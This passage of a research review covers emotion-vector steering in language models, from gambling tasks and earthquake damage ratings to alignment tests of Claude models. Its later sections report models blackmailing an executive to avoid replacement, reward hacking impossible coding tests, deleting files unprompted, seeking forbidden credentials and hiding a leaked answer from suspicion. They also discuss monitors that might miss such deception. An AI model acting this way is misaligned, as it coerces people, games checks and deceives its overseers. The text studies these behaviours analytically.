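Bechara and colleagues designed the task for patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who had normal intelligence but often decided against their own interests. Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept going back to A and B. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) proposes that the brain normally re-creates the bodily state that went with an earlier outcome, and that this state marks an option as good or bad, sometimes without the person noticing. The main criticism is that players can choose well without a hidden bodily signal. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic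 marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) questioned 20 students in detail during the game, and nearly all those who were choosing well could also say which decks were better. In two later experiments, Wright and Rakow found that skin conductance before a choice, the usual measure of a somatic marker, did not reliably predict good choices.

Maia and McClelland suggest that the patients had trouble abandoning a choice that had started well. When other researchers reordered the cards so that decks A and B no longer looked best at first, similar patients played about as well as healthy people.

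### A stored emotion vector

*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (Glover, 2026) applies Damasio's idea to Gemma-3-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. When the model reads about an event, a sparse autoencoder records which features are active at layer 22. Glover keeps the 50 features whose activity differs most from their average across all stored events and turns them into a vector, the "echo". When a new scene resembles the stored one, the software adds the echo at every token. The echo's strength is expressed as a fraction of the hidden state's typical length, so 0.05 means a twentieth of that length.

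It is doubtful how well these vectors represent particular emotions. Glover identified 310 features that respond only to emotional text, but the printed formula picks the 50 from all 16,384, so a vector could also represent the setting of the event. The vectors for awe, grief, fear and rage are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. An effect of the fear vector is therefore unlikely to be specific to fear, since the awe vector is almost the same.

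At a strength of 0.05, the vectors changed what Gemma wrote. Its stored memories included being robbed and being bitten by a dog in a warehouse district, and enjoying a sunny market. Gemma then continued stories set in new places, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, rated how threatening the stories were from 1 to 10 without being told which condition each came from. For a quiet street after sunset, the average rating was 3.45 with no memory, 4.88 with the vector, 6.60 with a written summary of the bad events and 7.33 with both. In the market, the vector lowered the rating from 2.45 to 1.80. The vector made the stories reflect more strongly how dangerous each place was, but the written summary had a larger effect.

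### One choice between two paths

Glover calls the next experiment an Iowa Gambling Task, but it has no decks, payoffs or repeated draws. Gemma chooses once between a blue path, where earlier travellers suffered injuries and delays, and a red path, where they arrived safely. Gemma strongly prefers blue and whichever option comes first, so choosing red always goes against at least one of these preferences. Each condition has 40 valid replies, half with each path first, and the vector has a strength of 0.20. Glover reports the overall percentages and some of the blue-first percentages, and the remaining counts follow by subtraction.

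| Condition | Chose red, blue first | Chose red, red first | Chose red overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 20% |
| Vector only | not given | not given | 22% |
| Written summary | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 52% |
| Summary and vector | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 80% |

The vector had no effect on its own, but it raised the share of good choices from 52% to 80% when Gemma also had the summary. Glover concludes that emotion turns knowledge into action. The results for each order of the paths suggest something narrower, that the vector weakened Gemma's tendency to take whichever path came first. Gemma took the first path in 37 of 40 replies with the summary alone, and in 24 with the vector added. All of the improvement came from the order in which the red path was second.

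At most, the experiment shows that some disturbance at layer 22 helped a small model act on a warning that it otherwise ignored. The vector doesn't simply push Gemma toward red, because it didn't change the choices without the summary. General disruption doesn't fully explain the result either, since random answers would also have made the choices worse when red came first. Gemma didn't learn from value, because it had no outcomes to learn from and the summary already described what had happened on the blue path. The software adds the same vector at every token, so unlike one of Damasio's markers, it isn't attached to either option.

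Glover reports no control with a random vector or a happy one, so it is unknown whether the disturbance had to be emotional. About half the replies at a strength of 0.20 turned into unrelated stories, and Glover analysed only valid ones, so the 80% covers only replies that stayed on the question. Making red the dangerous path would be a useful check, since the summary and the colour preference would then agree. The experimenter could also test for sensitivity to value by varying the harm on the blue path from a short delay to a serious injury and checking whether Gemma avoids that path more as the harm grows.

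Glover also takes the fourfold difference in strength to mean that faint unease affects a description, but only a strong feeling changes behaviour. Much of the difference may come from how the two effects were measured. A rating from 1 to 10 can register a small change, whereas a choice changes only when the vector's effect outweighs an existing preference. Suppose Gemma picks red 10% of the time, and the vector raises the log-odds of red by 0.75 at a strength of 0.05 and by 3 at 0.20. Gemma would then pick red 19% of the time at the lower strength and 69% at the higher one, and 20 replies are too few to reliably distinguish 19% from 10%. Glover describes a sharper jump, with no effect below 0.15, but only a larger sample could distinguish a real threshold from a gradual rise.

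### Anger before a long card game

Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, ran the full card game but induced anger with text instead of an emotion vector. They asked each model to imagine a scene that would make it angry and describe it in about 100 words without naming the emotion. They then put the description into the conversation as the model's answer to "How are you feeling right now?" and started the game. They did not tell the model to play angrily, so their method is closer to showing a person an emotional film clip than the fear prompts in the lottery experiments were. Three people who read a sample of the scenes named the intended emotion 95% of the time, which shows that the texts were emotional but not that they changed anything lasting in the model.

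The main experiments used GPT-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in three versions. Query received a list of all its past results before each choice, ReAct wrote a short line of reasoning each time, and Reflexion kept brief notes on strategy and revised them during play. Ho and colleagues ran each combination 18 times with and without anger on matched decks. They varied which letters stood for the good decks because the models were strongly biased toward certain letters on their first draw.

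Anger had no reliable effect on the quality of decisions. Ho and colleagues compared four measures over the first 40 cards in each of the 12 combinations. Two of the 48 tests were significant at the 5% level, about as many as expected by chance. Happiness, sadness and anxiety also did not substantially change long-run results in the version of GPT-oss-20b for which Ho and colleagues plot these emotions.

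These null results are tentative. Anger lowered profit in 10 of the 12 combinations, by an average of about 6% of the starting 2,000 points. The combinations share models and card schedules, so they aren't 12 independent tests, but a pooled analysis might find a small harmful effect. Scores were noisiest for Reflexion, the version whose learning most resembled people's, so the experiment could reliably detect only changes of at least three or four cards in every 20 for that version.

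Some of the agents had also learned nothing that anger could disrupt. Without anger, the ReAct version of Qwen2.5-7B had a score and a profit of exactly zero in every run. A player gets that result by taking ten cards from each deck, so the agent probably cycled through the decks in turn.

### Exploration and early commitment

Anger changed how some models explored the decks. Ho and colleagues counted the different decks a model tried in its first ten draws, and recorded "lock-in", the round at which it first began a run of three identical choices. In the Query version of Qwen2.5-7B, anger reduced exploration and brought lock-in forward by about 11 rounds (p = 0.0003). In the Query version of GPT-oss-20b, it increased exploration and delayed lock-in. The Qwen result would remain significant after correcting for the 12 combinations tested. However, lock-in may not indicate commitment to a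 strategy, because a player choosing decks at random would begin such a run at about round 19 on average.

Neither change led to significantly better or worse choices. The Query version of Qwen2.5-7B had the largest drop in score of any combination, from −4.1 to −11.7 over 40 cards. A drop would be expected if the model settled early on a bad deck, but this one was not statistically significant (p = 0.093). GPT-oss-20b scored 9.2 with and without anger.

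Ho and colleagues also conclude that anger can make models less sensitive to penalties. In the Reflexion version of GPT-oss-20b, runs that began with many bad cards recovered less in the next 20 rounds if the model was steered toward anger. This resembles the difficulty that Maia and McClelland attribute to brain-damaged patients. However, the pattern was significant in only one model, and Ho and colleagues looked for it after finding no average effect.

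For the same model they estimated something close to EV sensitivity. They assume that the probability of choosing a deck is proportional to

exp(βμ + γσ)

where μ is the deck's average result so far, and σ is larger for decks the model has rarely tried. A high β means that choices follow what the model has experienced. If two decks differ by 50 points a card and are equally familiar, a β of 0.05 makes the better one about 12 times as likely to be chosen, and a β of 0.02 only 2.7 times. This is a fairer measure than the usual score, which penalises a player for following early results that favour A and B. Under anger, β was lower in rounds 21 to 30. Ho and colleagues report no test of that difference, and γ was higher at about the same time, which would mean more interest in unfamiliar decks rather than less. The estimate gives a reason to look again with more runs, but doesn't establish that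 anger weakened the use of learned values.

### What a steered card game could measure

The two studies can't be used to compare vectors with prompts, because their tasks also differ. Glover applied a vector while a very small model made one choice, given the relevant facts. Ho and colleagues presented their scene once, before dozens of rounds of results that could easily outweigh it. Neither study steers a model with an emotion vector while the model learns from wins and losses.

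The game that Ho and colleagues built would let researchers steer the model only while it reads its results, to test whether the emotion distorts what it learns. They could also steer it only while it picks a card, to test whether the emotion distorts how it uses what it has learned.

The standard decks would be poor at detecting excessive fear, however. If a player gives penalties a weight of w, a card from A or B is worth an average of 100 − 125w dollars to them, and one from C or D is worth 50 − 25w. The two are equal at w = 0.5, so a model would prefer the bad decks only if anger made it discount penalties by more than half. Fear that raised w to 1.5, about the loss aversion that a fear vector produced in Qwen3-4B's coin flips, would double the good decks' perceived advantage from $50 to $100 per card. Steering a model toward fear could therefore improve its score. Maia and McClelland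 describe a version of the task in which the good decks also have the most variable results, and a model that always avoided large penalties would lose money in that version.

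## Fear steering in building damage assessment

The evidence from human studies is stronger for fear's effect on judgements of danger than for its effect on gambling. Zhou tested one such judgement in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model. The model used photographs taken after an earthquake to rate each building Green (inspected), Yellow (restricted use) or Red (unsafe). Adding a fear direction made it choose Red far more often, including for buildings that should have been rated Green or Yellow.

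### Two errors with different costs

A safety rating is a decision under risk, because an inspector can't be sure how dangerous a building is, and clearing a dangerous building has different consequences from closing a safe one. The Canterbury Television building in Christchurch, New Zealand, received a green sticker after an earthquake in September 2010. The Associated Press (2011) reported that inspectors had gone inside but had not opened up the walls or looked at the building plans. According to EERI's *Post-quake Inspections Mislead Building Occupants in Christchurch* (2018), the building collapsed in the February 2011 earthquake, killing 115 people.

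Marking a safe building unsafe does less harm than missing an unsafe one, but it still burdens the owner. According to *Why Has My Building Been Posted and What Does It Mean* (2019), a guide for owners, the owner of a building marked unsafe needs a permit to enter it and usually has to hire a contractor and either an engineer or an architect.

Suppose a missed danger costs M, a false alarm costs A, and a building is unsafe with probability p. Leaving it open costs p × M on average, and closing it costs (1 − p) × A. Closing is therefore the cheaper choice when

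p > A / (A + M)

If closing a safe building is as bad as leaving an unsafe one open, the inspector should close the building when it is more likely than not to be unsafe. If leaving an unsafe building open is ten times as bad, a 10% chance that it is unsafe is already enough to close it.

Over many buildings, of which a share q is unsafe,

average cost = q × (share of unsafe buildings missed) × M + (1 − q) × (share of other buildings flagged) × A

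This simplifies the expected value function that Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) use in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* to connect economic choices with perceptual ones. Their version also gives a value to each kind of correct answer.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separately measures how well an observer distinguishes two kinds of case and how readily the observer reports danger. It assumes that every building provides some amount of evidence of danger. Unsafe buildings provide more on average, but the two groups overlap. The observer answers Red whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

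Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two groups' average evidence, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that the observer demands a lot of evidence before answering Red. Both come from the hit rate H, the share of unsafe buildings flagged, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of other buildings flagged:

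d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Zhou's test set has 65 buildings, of which 37 are Red and 28 are Green or Yellow. Without steering, the model flagged 10 of the 37 and none of the 28. A false-alarm rate of zero would make d' infinite, so Zhou adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total:

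H = 10.5 / 38 = 0.276, so z(H) = −0.594

F = 0.5 / 29 = 0.017, so z(F) = −2.114

d' = −0.594 + 2.114 = 1.52

c = −½ × (−0.594 − 2.114) = 1.35

The model missed 27 unsafe buildings. Judging by Zhou's figures for each colour, it rated 16 of them Green and 11 Yellow. Its overall accuracy was 40%. Answering Red every time would have scored 57%, so accuracy alone is a poor guide here.

Better damage descriptions alone corrected almost half of the model's misses. This casts doubt on Zhou's conclusion that the model perceives the damage but is reluctant to report it, and that better recognition would not have fixed the problem. The model first describes the damage, then rates the building using that description, similar past cases and inspection rules. When Zhou replaced the model's descriptions with those published in the dataset, the model flagged 23 of the 37 unsafe buildings, still with no false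 alarms.

### A fear direction from photographs

The fear direction came from FindingEmo, a collection of photographs that people had labelled with the emotion of the whole scene. At each of layers 22, 23 and 24 of the model's 28, Zhou averaged the hidden states over 211 photographs labelled as fear, terror or apprehension and subtracted the average over 211 neutral ones.

If the fear photographs had included collapsed buildings, the vector might have represented rubble instead of fear. Zhou therefore removed photographs whose labels or search terms mentioned disasters, used a separate image model to find damage the labels had missed, and checked for near-copies of the test images. This excluded 45% of the fear photographs and 7% of the happy ones.

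Zhou chose the steering strength using emotional photographs before testing the model on buildings. Zhou excluded strengths at which the model gave the same emotion label to more than 80% of photographs or lost more than 15% of its accuracy. The chosen strength was half the average difference between fear and neutral photographs, or about 7% of the typical length of a hidden state.

The strength of the fear steering is hard to judge. It raised the share of photographs that the model labelled as fear by 8 percentage points in one set, from 5% to 13%, and by 46 points in another. Zhou does not explain the difference.

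### More hits and more false alarms

With the fear direction added during both stages, the model rated 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings Red (75.7%). It gave 38 Red ratings in total, so 10 were false alarms. Using the same correction as before, H is 28.5/38 = 0.75 and F is 10.5/29 = 0.36. These give a d' of 1.03 and a c of −0.16, which match the falls Zhou reports of 0.493 in d' and 1.515 in c.

Most of the counts in the table are calculated from Zhou's rates and totals, but those for the lowered threshold are worked out from the reported d' and c.

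| Condition | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | False alarms (of 28) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear direction added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear direction subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 2.17 |
| Random direction, same length | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Published descriptions, no steering | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | 0.91 |
| Lower threshold, no steering | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

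Subtracting the fear direction removed every Red rating. Adding and subtracting it had opposite effects, which is good evidence that the direction affects the ratings, but the d' of −0.11 doesn't measure how well the model distinguishes the two groups. Because the groups differ in size, a model that never answers Red gets this value from the correction alone. A saturated choice curve has the same problem.

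When steered with the random direction, the model found two more unsafe buildings, a change well within chance (p = 0.46). With a happiness direction at the same setting, it found one more (p = 0.84). Fear had a much larger effect than either, so neither a disturbance of that size nor a pleasant emotion would easily explain it.

However, Zhou tested only one random direction at this strength. Five more random directions, tested at twice the strength, raised the hit rate by at most 11 percentage points, compared with 62 for fear.

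The study also lacked a successful control with another unpleasant emotion. Zhou intended to use sadness, but every positive strength tested made the model label nearly all the photographs as sad. So a general sense that something is wrong might have had the same effect as fear.

### Whether discrimination fell

The criterion, c, is much like the position of a choice curve, and d' resembles its slope. A lower c means the model flags a building on less evidence, and a lower d' means its answers depend less on whether the building is unsafe. Both fell by Zhou's measures, so steering made the model more cautious but somewhat worse at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones.

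The size of the drop in d' is very uncertain, because the unsteered d' depends heavily on the absence of false alarms. If the unsteered model had made one false alarm, the same correction would have given it a d' of 1.03, and steering would not have measurably lowered it. In another test, Zhou doubled the activity of 256 individual neurons associated with fear. The model made one false alarm, and d' fell by 0.41 even though it also made one more hit. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would still make no false alarms among 28 buildings about one time in twenty. Zhou gives confidence intervals for the change in the hit rate but not for the changes in d' or c.

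Zhou also compared steering with the simplest alternative, keeping the unsteered model and lowering the probability of Red at which it flags a building. With the threshold set to give 38 Red ratings, as many as steering gave, d' was only 0.53. In standard signal detection theory, moving the threshold leaves d' unchanged because the evidence is the same, but here d' fell twice as much as it did under steering. So a fall in d' between two very different thresholds is weak evidence that the model has become worse at telling buildings apart.

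The individual ratings suggest that the steered model was still using evidence. It flagged 29 buildings that the unsteered model had not, and 19 of them were unsafe. Picking 29 at random from the buildings the unsteered model had not flagged would have found about 14 unsafe ones. Lowering the threshold instead flagged 28 more buildings, of which 15 were unsafe, hardly more than the 14 expected by chance.

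On this reading, the unsteered model's probabilities were of little use below its original threshold, and steering produced a better ranking. But steering and the lowered threshold differ by only three hits and three false alarms, and Zhou reports no test of that difference.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found less advantage for steering. They used vectors to make text models more likely to call a tool or take another action. On tasks with a fixed answer word, adding a constant to that word's score did as well as steering in 19 of 20 comparisons.

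They also gave 44 models questions with graded evidence, such as whether to use a humidifier in a slightly or dangerously dry room, and fitted a logistic curve with a slope and a crossing point. This is the same analysis as a choice curve, and it would also suit the earthquake dataset, which records the severity of six hazards in each building. Zhou could plot the rate of Red ratings against severity, with and without steering.

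### Fear changed the description

Most of the effect came from the first stage, in which the model described the photographs. Steering only during this stage produced 27 hits and 9 false alarms, and accounted for 94% of the full increase in hits. Steering only while the model chose the rating, with the original descriptions kept word for word, added one hit.

This complicates the claim that fear moved a decision threshold. When steering was limited to the first stage, the vector was off by the time the model chose a rating, so steering could only have changed the rating through the description and the past cases and rules retrieved with it. Signal detection theory can't distinguish a lower threshold from every building looking more dangerous. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* makes this point about human perception, where the two explanations are equally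 valid without a direct measure of the internal state. Zhou's results fit a change in perceived danger better than a change in how much danger the model tolerates. A change in perceived danger is also closer to what the human studies found.

Adding the fear direction raised the average total severity in the model's descriptions from 5.0 to 6.6. Subtracting it also raised severity, from 5.3 to 6.6, even though the final ratings moved the opposite way. Agreement on the type of construction, such as wood frame or masonry, fell to 27 of the 65 buildings. Fear could explain exaggerated damage, but not changes in the reported construction type. Some of the change therefore looks like general disruption of the descriptions, and comparing steered and unsteered descriptions of the same buildings would help show how much.

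### When the extra caution is worth its cost

Steering reduced the misses from 27 to 9 and increased the false alarms from 0 to 10. On this test set, that is an improvement if a missed danger is more than about 0.56 times (10 / 18) as bad as a false alarm. Given what happened in Christchurch, almost anyone would accept 10 more false alarms to avoid 18 misses.

Whether fear steering is worthwhile, however, depends on how common unsafe buildings are, and they make up 57% of the test set. If only 5% of 1,000 inspected buildings were unsafe, steering would lead to about 24 fewer missed dangers and 339 more false alarms at the same error rates. It would then be worthwhile only if a missed danger were at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm. In a city with few engineers, hundreds of unnecessary closures might also delay the inspection of buildings that are really dangerous. The best steering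 strength therefore depends on the earthquake and the available inspectors as well as the model.

### A small test of one reconstructed system

Zhou's single-author study covers one model, one collection of emotional photographs and 65 buildings. Some of those buildings were damaged in the same earthquakes as buildings in the training set, from which the system retrieves past cases. The large rise in Red ratings is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the increase in the hit rate runs from 31 to 67 percentage points. The evidence that ratings improved overall is much weaker. Zhou made 24 comparisons of macro-F1, a score that averages performance over the three colours, and only one remained significant after correcting for multiple tests.

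The way Zhou rebuilt SeisMLLM may also partly explain why the model answers Red too rarely. Zhou left out the training that the original developers gave the part that describes the photographs, and the rebuilt version reached 40% accuracy, compared with the 66% reported for the published system. The published system may answer Red more often. If so, it would have fewer misses for the same fear direction to correct, and steering could still add false alarms.

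Zhou did not compare steering with a prompt that asks the model to be cautious, or one that explains how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. Either prompt would be easier to use than a steering vector, and there is some reason to expect it to work. In *Represented but misread* (2026), manipulations of language models' response bias reliably moved the criterion in all 14 comparisons without saturation, but reliably changed d' in only three. A prompt could still overshoot, as the fear prompt did in the lotteries. Counting hits and false alarms for several wordings on the same 65 buildings would show whether the fear vector has any advantage over a plain instruction.

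## Desperation and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues used the 171 emotion vectors described earlier to steer Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, through tasks in which it could escape a bad outcome by breaking the rules. These tasks were longer than those in the earthquake study, where a model with 7 billion parameters rated the damage to one building at a time. Steering Claude toward desperation made it break the rules more often, and steering it toward calm made it do so less often.

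### Emotion vectors, danger and preferences

The two main directions in which these vectors vary correspond roughly to valence and arousal. The first, which accounts for 26% of the variation, runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second, which accounts for 15%, separates serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this structure surprising, and expect that a simple model of word meanings might produce something similar.

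In the messages about Tylenol, the "afraid" vector reading just before the model's reply rose as the dose approached life-threatening levels, while the "calm" reading fell. In one version, the user feels great after taking the drug and asks for help getting more. Early layers barely distinguished 1,000 mg from 8,000 mg, but in later layers the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose. Since this user expresses no fear, the reading must reflect the model's assessment of the situation. The reading increases with the danger, much as a choice curve follows the EV gap, but it does not measure a choice. A larger dose makes harm more likely and more severe, so the test cannot show whether the vector tracks the likelihood of harm or its severity.

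To measure the model's preferences, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and had it choose between every pair, in both orders. They converted the 4,032 answers into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then added an emotion vector at a strength of 0.5, only on the words describing half of the activities. A "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and a "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player 212 points ahead has a 77% chance of winning, and one 303 points behind has a 15% chance.

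This design attaches the emotion to particular options, so it is closer to Damasio's markers than Glover's experiment was. But none of the activities had uncertain payoffs, so the result is about the model's preferences, not how it handles risk.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" reading first rises while the model reads the executive's pleas to a colleague to keep quiet. It rises again when the model reasons that only seven minutes remain and decides to threaten the executive. It returns to normal as the model goes back to routine emails.

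An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that steering toward more desperation and less calm raised the rate to 72%, which made the odds of blackmail about nine times as high, and that steering the opposite way lowered it to 0%. Sofroniew and colleagues describe steering with each vector separately, so the 72% may come from the "desperate" vector alone.

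| Steering | Effect on blackmail |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More |
| More "calm" | Less |
| Less "calm" | More, with extreme wording |
| Less "nervous" | More |
| More "happy" | Less |
| More "sad" | Less |
| Moderate anger | More |
| Strong anger | The model exposes the affair instead |

Steering probably didn't increase blackmail merely by disrupting the model. To blackmail the executive, the model has to connect facts from different emails and write a credible threat, which a confused model should do less often. The decreases need more careful controls, because any vector that disrupted the plan would lower the rate. Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?* that happy and sad vectors both lowered it. Pleasantness alone therefore cannot explain the effects, and a fall in blackmail is weak evidence that calm in particular was responsible.

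When steered strongly toward anger, the model told the whole company about the affair. This would lower the measured blackmail rate even though the executive was no better off, so that rate alone can be misleading. Telling everyone also destroyed the model's leverage, which an agent still weighing its own survival would have kept. Strong anger may therefore have weakened the model's response to payoffs, but exposing the affair would also make sense for an agent that wanted revenge.

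### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

The coding tasks had requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and used a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task.

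Activation of the "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the shortcut passed the tests. Steering with this vector made the model reward hack more, and steering with the "calm" vector made it do so less.

Subtracting "calm" increased cheating, which came with outbursts in capital letters and open questions about whether the model was supposed to cheat. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning was composed and methodical. An audit that searches the reasoning for emotional words, like the one Lin and colleagues tried, would miss those cases. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring the vectors directly as an early warning of misconduct.

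### A gamble without stated odds

Blackmail is a gamble in the ordinary sense. If Alex does nothing, replacement is nearly certain. A threat might prevent it, or might fail and make matters worse. Let V be the value to Alex of avoiding replacement, C the extra cost of a failed threat and p the chance that the threat works. Leaving ethics aside, the threat is worth making when

p × V > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + V)

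With invented values of V = 100 and C = 300, the chance of success, p, must exceed 75% for blackmail to be worthwhile. If desperation doubles V, a chance above 60% is enough. Desperation could also make the model overestimate p, underestimate C or give less weight to the rule against blackmail. Each of these would raise the blackmail rate without changing the model's appetite for risk.

The scenarios don't state the odds or the payoffs, so they can't provide a choice curve. When the rate rose from 22% to 72%, the model may still have been sensitive to its chance of success, or it may have become willing to make threats however poor its chances were. Likewise, the 0% rate could mean that calm made the model refuse on principle, or that it would still blackmail someone for a larger gain.

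A better test would vary the scenario's facts. The emails could suggest that the executive gives in easily, or that he has reported earlier threats to the police, and the replacement could be permanent or last a day. If the steered model still made fewer threats when they were likely to fail, desperation would have changed how readily it made threats without removing its sensitivity to consequences. The coding tasks would allow a similar test if the stated probability that someone would inspect the code varied between prompts.

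### Calm with the opposite effect

Results for a later model complicate the idea that calm makes models safer. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published with the model in 2026, Anthropic studied destructive actions during coding work, such as deleting files the user had not asked the model to delete. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action and had an earlier version of the model continue them, with and without steering.

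Steering with vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In transcripts without steering, destructive actions also tended to follow higher readings on pleasant emotions and lower readings on unpleasant ones. Anthropic's explanation is that pleasant states push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones make it stop and consider the risks.

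The two studies do not strictly contradict each other. Deleting the wrong files is usually a careless mistake, which a pause can prevent. Blackmail takes planning, so less deliberation might make it rarer. Measuring how "calm" steering changes the length of the reasoning in the blackmail test would help to test this explanation. If it is right, an emotion vector's effect on risky conduct depends on whether the danger comes from thinking too little or from reasoning toward a bad plan.

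The system card also describes a result similar to the one for strong anger. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active while the model searched for login credentials it should not have used. Strengthening the feature suppressed the search, because the model began to refuse the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased misconduct and stronger steering reduced it. Testing a vector at only one strength could therefore be misleading about whether it increases or reduces a behavior.

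### Results on open models

Other researchers have found similar maps of emotion in models that anyone can download. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B that correlated with valence at 0.76 and 0.83 respectively. In Gemma, however, valence was strong in early layers and collapsed toward the later ones. Hong (2026) repeated the first part of Anthropic's study on Llama-3.1-8B, and 9 of 11 checks succeeded. The correlation between a vector's readings and its steering effects was larger in magnitude than in Sonnet 4.5 (0.96 against 0.85), but Hong also reports a notable difference in how steering changed behaviour.

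*Gemotions*, a replication on the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, includes the blackmail scenario, with 100 trials per condition. Valence was the dominant direction at all 11 layers examined, but the next direction separated hostile from tranquil emotions and did not correspond cleanly to arousal.

| Steering of Gemma 4 | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| "Calm" added | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| "Desperate" added | 89% |
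| "Calm" subtracted | 91% |

The rates are in the expected order, but none of the differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. Even the largest, between 82% and 91%, has a p-value of about 0.06. *Gemotions* attributes the small range partly to the high baseline. A high baseline could hide an effect of desperation, but it leaves ample room for calm to lower the rate, and calm lowered it by only four points. The steering, at a strength of 0.05 on one layer, may have been too weak for this model.

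Two informal experiments on smaller Gemma models had different results. In Gemma 3 12B, steering with a vector that contrasts desperation with calm changed the blackmail rate from 67% to 80% in one direction and to 13% in the other, with at most 20 runs per condition. At twice that strength, random vectors of equal length made the model produce nonsense, so its blackmail rate was zero.

In Gemma-2-2B, by contrast, steering toward "calm and confident" raised cheating from 26% to 44% on a coding task with a threat of shutdown, and steering the other way lowered it to 4%. With 50 runs per condition, the rise from 26% to 44% could be due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 44% is too large for that. On a similar task where the available way to cheat was to copy a stored answer, the same vector lowered cheating from 46% to 8%. The vectors for calm and for confidence were nearly parallel, with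 a cosine similarity of 0.88, so the experiment may have tested general pleasantness. The first result is closer to Mythos Preview's than to Sonnet 4.5's, but the reversal between the two tasks is a reason not to expect a fixed relation between calm and honesty.

### What the emotion labels mean

Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything. Critics accept that the vectors change behaviour but dispute the emotional description.

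Peiris (2026) proposes in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors represent situations. A story about a desperate person usually describes someone running out of options, so a vector made from such stories may represent the lack of options. Adding it would make the model continue the text as an agent in that position would, without requiring anything like an emotion.

Several results in the Mythos Preview system card fit this interpretation. When the model tried to prove an inequality that could not be proved, the "desperate" reading rose with each failure and fell once the model settled on a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that the readings tracked whether the model had a way forward. In the tests of destructive actions, vectors for personality traits such as "perfectionist" and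 "cautious" had the same effect as the paranoia vector, which suggests that all of them may represent a situation that calls for care.

The proof is weaker evidence than Peiris suggests, because a person who wrongly believes they have succeeded also feels satisfied. Peiris also writes that desperation steering changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour, which is the opposite of the coding result. The situational account is also open to Peiris's objection that the emotional account is hard to falsify. Peiris's reason is that one can choose a different emotion to explain each kind of misconduct, but one can just as easily choose a different situation.

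In one episode, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to its task, used it and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Sparse-autoencoder features for cheating were active, but Anthropic did not report the emotion readings. One proposed test is to check those readings. If they were flat, a monitor based on emotion vectors would miss this kind of deception. Another is to check whether, during reward hacking, features related to cheating become active before the "desperate" reading rises. If they do, desperation would look more like a by-product of the situation than a cause of the decision.

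Goldenberg and Gross object on different grounds. They argue that human emotions involve interpreting a situation and then reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation. They accept that Sonnet 4.5 does something like the interpreting, but find no evidence of the reorganising, and describe the vectors as learned representations of emotional concepts. The Mythos Preview results provide some of that evidence, since emotion vectors changed how much the model deliberated before it acted. A vector could also narrow attention, because it changes the hidden states from which the model calculates how much weight to give each earlier token. Measuring those weights with and without a fear vector would show whether it does.

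Williams asks for evidence about motivation. An unpleasant state should make an agent try to end or avoid its cause, and try harder as the state becomes more intense. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test this systematically, because they steered with individual emotions and not along the valence direction itself. Their results are also compatible with a model that represents what a desperate character would do and then writes that character's next action. The blackmail scenario cannot rule this out, because the model plays Alex throughout.
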